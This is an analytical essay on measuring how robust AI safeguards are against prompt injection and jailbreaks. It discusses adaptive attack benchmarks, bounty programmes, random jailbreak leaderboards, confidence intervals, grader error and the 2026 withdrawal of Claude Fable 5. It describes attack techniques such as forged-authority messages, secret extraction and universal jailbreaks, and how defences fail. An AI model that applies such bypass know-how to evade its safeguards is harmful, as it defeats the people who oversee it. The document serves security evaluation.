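These figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because the team largely followed each defence's original evaluation, and those evaluations differ. The automated attack on the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, which a stranger sending invoices would not see. But participants in the competition had much less information and still succeeded in every scenario.

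The MELON result is a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. Hiding the design lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 76%, but the defence still usually failed. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases, because the static attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40 known to be vulnerable.

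### The first attempt and the next fourteen

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a static benchmark allows, and also learns from them. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, helps to separate the two effects. It has 21 scenarios in which one language model does a task, such as rating a supplier in an audit, while another tries to make it break a rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, and each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

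The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. The researchers scored the contests twice, once counting only the first round and once counting all of them.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% (25 of 315) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% (30 of 315) |
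| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% (53 of 315) |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of success rates for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same 0% to 1% for the first round. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, so they could go higher with more rounds.

Even an attacker who learned nothing would do better with 15 attempts than with one. First-round attacks succeeded in 3 of the 945 contests. If every later round had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have won about 5% of contests within 15 rounds, but they won 11.4%. The 5% estimate is unreliable because it is based on only three successes. A separate experiment on three scenarios is better evidence that learning helps. With 15 attempts each, an attacker who could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and one who could not won none of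 36.

Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time, and in 17 of 54 when it remembered earlier rounds. An office gate that checks every message in isolation lacks this advantage.

Results differ widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a secret in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, Gemini gave in 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never. The forged-message result matters more to a firm whose assistant pays invoices.

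Repairs can also work against some attacks and not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. In the two scenarios with forged authority, successful attacks fell from 13 and 10 of 45 contests to zero. The secret still leaked in 18 of 45 contests, as before.

The benchmark's design partly explains the gap between the first round and the fifteenth. Its designers revised the scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary tasks. The main experiment also used no tools and no separate gate, and the software around a model can matter a great deal. In a related competition, all teams used the same model but wrote their own software around it, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between their defences.

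### Objections to adaptive testing

A supplier whose gate fails such a test may object, with some justification, that no real fraudster has the source code, the classifier's scores and a cluster of fast processors. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attack succeeds, doesn't know which defence is running and has a small budget. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% under static attack to 28%. The stronger attack by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% in a different set-up. The attacker's resources probably explain part of the difference, but even the weak attacker's results show that the static score of 0% was badly misleading.

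Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't specify the action, for example by telling the assistant to do whatever an email asks. An assistant that handles a firm's mail will often get instructions like that.

It makes sense to test against attackers of different strengths. Results against fully informed testers will still be relevant if the design leaks, while results against testers with an outsider's access better estimate what the firm faces today. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) separates whether an attack is possible from whether it is feasible, and compares attacks at equal cost to the attacker. The firm might accept a gate that experts can beat if beating it costs more than a fraudster could steal. But that cost can drop sharply once somebody publishes or automates the attack.

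Another complaint is that nobody can reproduce the results. Ma and colleagues raise it about the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, many of which involved a person. This is a minor problem when an attack succeeds, because the tester can save the message that worked and the firm can send it again. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, running each sequence three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the other two.

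A recorded attack is good evidence about the system it beat but a poor test of other systems. The replays also failed about a third of the time against the original model, so one failed replay doesn't prove that a repair worked.

Reproducibility matters more when testers find nothing, because the firm then needs to know how hard they tried. Testers can rerun an automated attack such as AutoDojo with the same budget, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a gate. Human testers are still necessary. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

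The objection I would least like to dismiss is that a failed attack may only mean a weak tester.

Nasr and colleagues accept that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, almost all of which had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. Language models used as attackers may also refuse to write an attack because of their safety training. Using several models helps somewhat. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times the budget.

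The firm can also check how well its testers find weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying an attack on defences that others have already broken and on models with a deliberate flaw. The supplier could prepare ten copies of the gate, each with a different hidden weakness. If the testers find only two of the ten, their failure to break the real gate is weak evidence that it is secure. Finding all ten would make that evidence stronger, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

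Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against explicit rules. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker could have gone back to the fixed attacks, so 2.6% understates what an attacker can achieve. The researchers stress that they used a single attack template and a weak model.

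Sometimes testers can't mount a proper adaptive attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles this well by identifying the one defence that the researchers lacked the budget to attack adaptively, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a good result.

### Can mathematics settle the question?

No number of failed attacks proves that every attack will fail, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST announced the result as a mathematical proof in June 2026.

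Vassilev starts with the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. He then picks a number *n* and considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

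Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. But the proof shows that no program that short can output this prompt. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

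The argument does not establish the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without computing that length. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks, so none of the prompts in the proof gets through. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, because it is finite and no adversarial prompt can get past it. Such a filter is useless, but the proof contains no assumption about usefulness that would rule it out.

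Vassilev's practical advice is still sound, and the long record of broken defences is reason enough to follow it. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage, with the aim of making attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Other impossibility results have more carefully stated conditions. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them can't make every output safe. The proof assumes that the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, and that the space of prompts is connected, so no gap separates the safe prompts from the rest. Because the software leaves safe prompts unchanged up to the boundary of the safe region and can't make sudden jumps, it must also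 leave some prompt on the boundary unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers that only block, to filters on outputs or to human review.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof does not rule out an effective gate on payments, since such a gate judges proposed payments and can refuse them outright.

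### Limits that hold whatever the attacker writes

Proof can also help the defender, particularly when a mechanism limits actions instead of judging text. For example, suppose the office assistant can pay out at most $500 a day. Proving that this cap holds requires three assumptions: every payment passes through the module that enforces the cap, the module correctly adds up the day's payments and rejects any that would take the total above $500, and neither the assistant nor outsiders can alter the module. If these assumptions hold, the assistant can't exceed the cap even if a fraudster keeps revising an invoice, because the module doesn't read invoices.

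Narisetty and colleagues connect such mechanisms to the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a component that checks every access to a protected resource. A reference monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. A language model with billions of parameters is too large to verify, unlike a few lines of code that add up payments.

The exact rule matters as much as the proof. A cap of $500 on each payment, with no daily total, would allow a hundred payments of $499. *LLM Censorship* (2023) describes the same problem for text, where an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from individually permissible pieces. Adding a daily cap would limit the total paid, but it would not ensure that the money goes to the right person.

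More ambitious rules need more assumptions. The firm could allow payments only to accounts from a trusted source, but the software would then have to track each account number's source. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such systems usually trust whatever the user types. If an employee pastes a fraudster's text into an instruction, the software will treat the fraudster's account number as trusted, and the rule will allow the payment.

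Strict rules can stop useful work. CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data, completed 77% of tasks in a test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to its designers' figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues. No injection succeeded within its threat model.

Evidence from adaptive tests of defences that enforce fixed rules is limited but encouraging. Ma and colleagues found that five defences stopped almost all static attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but only Progent also held up against their adaptive attacker. Progent checks actions against fixed rules, but a language model can write those rules, and Progent can still allow a harmful action if it correctly applies a bad rule.

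Statistical guarantees are weaker than proofs of this kind. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to certify a limit on a guardrail's miss rate. The certificate holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the paper explicitly excludes adaptive attackers. Such a certificate could support the firm's claim about the assistant's own mistakes, but not a claim about fraudsters, who can choose cases unlike any in the calibration data.

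The office could combine a proof with an adaptive test. The cap would limit losses to $15,000 in a 30-day month even if the gate failed completely, and testers could attack the gate to find out how much of that a fraudster could get. They should also look for a way to pay that bypasses the module, because the proof assumes that none exists.

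## Measuring how hard a mechanism is to bypass

Testers who keep attacking the office gate will probably get a payment through eventually, so the firm needs to know how much effort that takes. Researchers measure this effort in several units, and a mechanism can look strong in one unit and weak in another.

### Four units of effort

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that succeed, one form of the attack success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, uses it to measure prompt injection by an automated attacker.

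When successes are rare, researchers often count bypasses per thousand queries. They may count only attacks that come close to a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons. The exact threshold varies between studies. Other researchers measure how many hours an expert needs to find the first bypass, or how much the search costs.

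| Unit | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Every attempt has the same chance, whatever the attacker has learned |
| Bypasses per thousand queries | Each query represents about the same amount of effort |
| Expert hours to the first bypass | Real attackers have the testers' skill, knowledge and equipment |
| Money | Real attackers pay the same prices and already own the same tools |

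With enough assumptions, the firm can convert one unit of difficulty into another. It claims that at most 1 in 100 outsiders can obtain a payment with 1,000 messages. At that limit, if every message has the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *p* is about 0.00001, or 0.01 successes per thousand messages. A fraudster who writes 100 messages an hour would average about one success per 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, each success would cost about $50,000.

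Each step can be badly wrong. A fraudster who learns from refusals needs fewer messages, and one who uses a program to write them needs almost no time. The firm should therefore ask for results in the unit the testers measured.

Testers sometimes report only how much effort they spent. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. A search this large is evidence of robustness only when combined with what it found.

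### Anthropic's bounty programmes

In January 2025, Anthropic published the first large measurement of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested a prototype that screened the user's prompts and the model's answers. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. They offered participants up to $15,000 to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

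The programme rewarded universal jailbreaks because one leaked answer rarely enables a serious attack. Someone without training would need help with many steps, and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary comes from the lower end of that range. One report appeared to succeed, but the software had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic attributed this to the software rather than the classifier, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

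The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it unsuitable for ordinary customers. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results are not evidence about the version with the acceptable refusal rate.

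A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, beginning with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Participants now faced eight questions and could earn a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the details an unguarded model would reveal, and separate model calls scored the answers against it. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model.

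| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

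The savings in computing are large and don't depend on rare events. In the newest system, a probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. If the rebuilt 2025 design added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as the original did, the newest system adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. The fall is smaller, about a third, when measured against their own rebuilt version of the old design, which refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, during which the system evaluated real traffic without blocking anything.

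No bounty participant found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding something that other people could find. Their pay may be part of the reason, since people who can break such a system may have better-paid work. In the fourth campaign, participants spent about 1,736 hours and made one qualifying find. Even if that find earned the full $35,000, the reward would come to about $20 per hour across all participants, not counting smaller prizes.

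### What 13 finds and 2 finds can establish

The measured rate halves from the first system to the second and is even lower for the fourth. The firm should check how much of the drop could be due to chance before concluding that each redesign made the classifiers harder to bypass.

If finds occur independently at a constant average rate, and a test yields λ finds on average, the probability of exactly *k* finds follows the Poisson distribution:

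P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The exact 95% interval contains the values of λ reasonably compatible with the count. It runs from 6.9, where the chance of 13 or more finds is 2.5%, to 22.2, where the chance of 13 or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by 695 gives the interval for the rate per thousand queries.

| System | Finds | 95% interval for the average number of finds | 95% interval per thousand queries |
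|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier first | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe first | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and the first two have the same upper bound. The second system could be ten times as hard to break as the first, or no harder.

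Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is better. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 finds would have had about a 25% chance of falling on the second, which received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries. Two or fewer finds would then fall on it about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the first and fourth systems gives about 15%. Neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

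The three newer systems, pooled, had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If all were equally hard to break, the newer group would do this well or better only about 4.5% of the time. All three newer systems read the prompt and the answer together, so there is moderate evidence that this change helped. The data are not enough to rank the three against each other.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat queries as independent. A tester usually has an idea and then sends hundreds or thousands of queries to refine it, so a good idea may produce several finds and a bad one none. If four people made all 13 finds, each by varying one idea, the evidence would amount to about four discoveries. The interval would then run from about a quarter to two and a half times the measured rate, instead of from about half to 1.7 times.

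The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. In the fourth campaign, participants sent an average of one query every 32 seconds. If they had used scripts to send twice as many queries without having any new ideas, the measured rate per query would have halved, but the classifier would have been no harder to break.

The campaigns differed in other ways. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards to favour universal attacks, and stopped deducting credits for queries. It also showed participants sample questions with their rubrics. The samples probably made finds more likely, while free queries probably increased the number of queries per find, but nobody can say which effect was larger. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters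 much more than the model it protects.

#### Hours give a different ranking

The single find against the newest system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the systems are equally hard to bypass. By average time, the newest system does slightly worse than the third, which averaged 33 hours, and the second system's average was higher still.

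Both statistics exclude the people who found nothing. Dividing the total hours, including theirs, by the number of finds gives a better estimate, which is 1,736 hours per find for the newest system. That system had only one find, so the 95% interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

A criminal who hired participants at random would need about 1,736 hours of their work for each find, but 30 hours might be enough for a criminal as skilled as the person who succeeded.

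### Random attacks on four leading models

The results of a bounty programme depend on who takes part. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, reduced this dependence by drawing most of its attacks at random. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so they did not adapt to a model's replies.

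The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request with four models would take 2.16 million queries, not counting follow-up messages. FAR.AI therefore filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and area:

1. Each attack faces 8 requests and goes forward if at least 4 succeed.
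2. The survivors face 24 new requests and go forward if at least half succeed.
3. The remaining attacks face all 72 requests. Those that succeed on at least 75%, or 54 requests, count as universal jailbreaks for that model and area.

The first stage uses 240,000 queries and removes most of the weak attacks. FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July 2026 on the then-leading models of four companies. The table counts an attack once if it was universal in at least one of the five areas.

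| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Because FAR.AI drew the attacks at random, the usual statistics apply much better to its results than to those of the bounty programmes. Random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok 4.5 (95% interval 5.0% to 8.0%) and 1.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 1.1% to 2.8%). Grok 4.5 was clearly easier to break with attacks of this kind.

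Expertise mattered much more than the choice between these two models. Of the expert's attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did not tailor them to any model, so a specialist attacking one model could probably do better.

The cost estimates imagine an attacker who works through random attacks one at a time. This attacker tries each on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues up to 103 requests to confirm that it's universal. The estimated cost is roughly

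price per query × queries per attack × number of attacks tried

with an adjustment that raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another. Changing the assumptions moved the dollar amounts but never the order of the models.

The $58 covers only queries to the model, not collecting the 67 building blocks, writing the software or paying the people who did that work. Timm and colleagues accept that the amounts are real prices only for someone who already has their tools. Others can use the amounts to compare which model is cheaper to break.

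### When testers find nothing

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need a different calculation, because a success rate of 0 out of 1,000 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Let *p* be the true share of attacks that work. The chance that *n* random attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5%:

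(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* random trials produce no success, then the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The office can use the rule to plan its test. The firm needs about 300 campaigns of up to 1,000 messages each, all unsuccessful, to support the claim that at most 1 in 100 outsiders can obtain a payment. The rule also applies to hours of testing. If participants in Anthropic's first programme spent at least 3,242 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, then people like them would find at most about one per 1,080 hours.

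For FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, the upper limit is 0.3%. That sounds small, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Finding nothing in the sample is compatible with roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the combinations that FAR.AI's building blocks allow. (The figure is approximate because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over 23 basic types of attack.)

The limit applies only to someone who picks attacks the way FAR.AI did, because a deliberate search can find rare failures that random tests miss. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the expert's attacks succeeded about 26 times as often as random ones.

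The expert's 500 failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore better evidence than the 1,000 random failures. But by the rule of three, they are still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.6% for attacks that this person would compose in this way. The rule gives no limit for a different expert or for attacks that use other building blocks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, although they expect such attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust models.

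#### Where the $14,200 comes from

In an appendix, Timm and colleagues explain how they estimate an attacker's costs when none of their test attacks succeed. With no successes, the estimated number of attacks needed would be infinite, so they assume the highest success rate that the rule of three allows. For 1,000 random attacks, that is one success in about 333 tries. They conclude with 95% confidence that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker must spend at least $14,200 to find it.

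That wording is too strong. The calculation gives a lower limit on the average effort a random search takes, and a lucky attacker can succeed with far less. At a success rate of 0.3% per try, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 tries. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers who don't search at random.

The $14,200 limit is also doubtful. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the published figures work out at about $4 to $5 per attack tried, so 333 attacks would cost between $1,200 and $1,700. Queries to the two stronger models may cost more, but FAR.AI gives the same limit for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing. The limit hardly changes when the attacker skips the initial 8-request check, although that check reduces the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 in chemistry from $719 to $102.

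FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), relies on the $14,200 figure. If it used $1,200 to $1,700 instead, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models would be at least twenty- to thirtyfold. The ranking would not change, and the true gap could still be much larger than a hundredfold.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

FAR.AI used the language model GPT-5.4-mini as a grader because there were hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read. The grader scored each answer on how fully it complied with the request, how relevant it was and how much harmful detail it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks.

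FAR.AI's staff checked the grader's reliability by labelling 600 answers by hand. They then reviewed every disagreement without knowing which verdict was the grader's. The grader had counted 2.3% of the real failures as successes and 23.6% of the real successes as failures.

Let *t* be the true success rate of an attack and *g* the rate that the grader reports. The grader recognises 76.4% of the successes and adds 2.3% of the failures:

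*g* = 0.764*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (*g* − 0.023) / 0.741

An attack with a reported success rate of 40% has a true rate of about 51%. The correction is larger at FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, which corresponds to a true rate of 98%. Even a perfect attack would have a reported rate of only about 76% on average. An attack that worked on 75% of the requests would have a reported rate of about 58% and almost never qualify, so the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably too low by FAR.AI's own definition.

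The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would average only 67% and would usually fall short of the threshold. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's attacks against the earlier Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold.

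The correction also depends on how FAR.AI chose the 600 answers. For the 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it deliberately took about equal numbers of graded successes and graded failures. Any success the grader missed was graded as a failure, so a sample with more graded failures would have given a higher miss rate.

A second method starts from the grader's verdicts on the same 400 answers. Of the 206 graded failures, 58 were actually successes, and of the 194 graded successes, 6 were actually failures. If those proportions held for an attack with a reported success rate of 75%, its true rate would be about 80%, compared with 98% under the other method. Both methods show that the grader understates success, but they give different estimates of how much.

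The other 200 answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two companies whose current models withstood every attack. None of these answers was a real success for the attacker, so the sample can't show how often the grader would miss one on those models. That miss rate matters most for interpreting the current models' scores of zero.

### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

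The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and measures the effort needed to bypass their safeguards by how long its own experts take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

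The second system was probably much better defended, but the two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new attack.

Two systems also can't establish a trend for the whole industry, and the institute doesn't claim they do. It found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards were usually much weaker outside biology, and progress was more limited for models that anyone can download and modify. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

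More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is less than the earlier seven hours, but it doesn't show that progress stopped, because the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours was for biology, which companies defend more heavily. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

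Counting expert hours also leaves out automated work. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes four of the institute's experts using their own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts. The same work might take far longer without that software, or only minutes with a better version.

The results for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of test matters. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The following week, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none.

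These results can both be true. The institute's experts had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more about the safeguards than an ordinary user. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance and used only the public interface. OpenAI may also have repaired some of the weaknesses before launch, since its policy is to reproduce reported jailbreaks, fix them and test again. Neither test measured how long a skilled outsider would need to bypass the safeguards by revising each attack while seeing only the model's replies.

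## Judging the severity of a reported bypass

Suppose a tester gets a payment past the office gate. This proves that the gate doesn't stop everything, but not how much harm the bypass can do. The tester may have obtained $12 for a supplier the firm already owed, or the full $500 daily cap for a stranger. The bypass may work on one invoice or on all of them.

Someone who hears only that a bypass exists knows none of this but may still have to act within hours. In June 2026, users lost access to a leading AI model for almost three weeks because of a disagreement over one such report.

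### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. These safeguards matter because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

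Anthropic said at launch that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But within hours the institute found a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges, and within days it extended the jailbreak to longer agent tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites this result from Anthropic's documentation.

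On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

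Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

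### What the two sides disagreed about

The order didn't explain the government's concern in detail, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar, and that other models fell below it and so were not national security threats. For models at or above that level, the administration wanted to make sure the government's own security systems were ready. On this reasoning, even a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, because it might lead to much more dangerous abilities.

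A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's response, saying the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This criticism has some merit, because nobody can establish in one day how far a new technique extends, and a short pause would have given both sides time to find out. But a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and that the government had not objected.

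Anthropic set out its position the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

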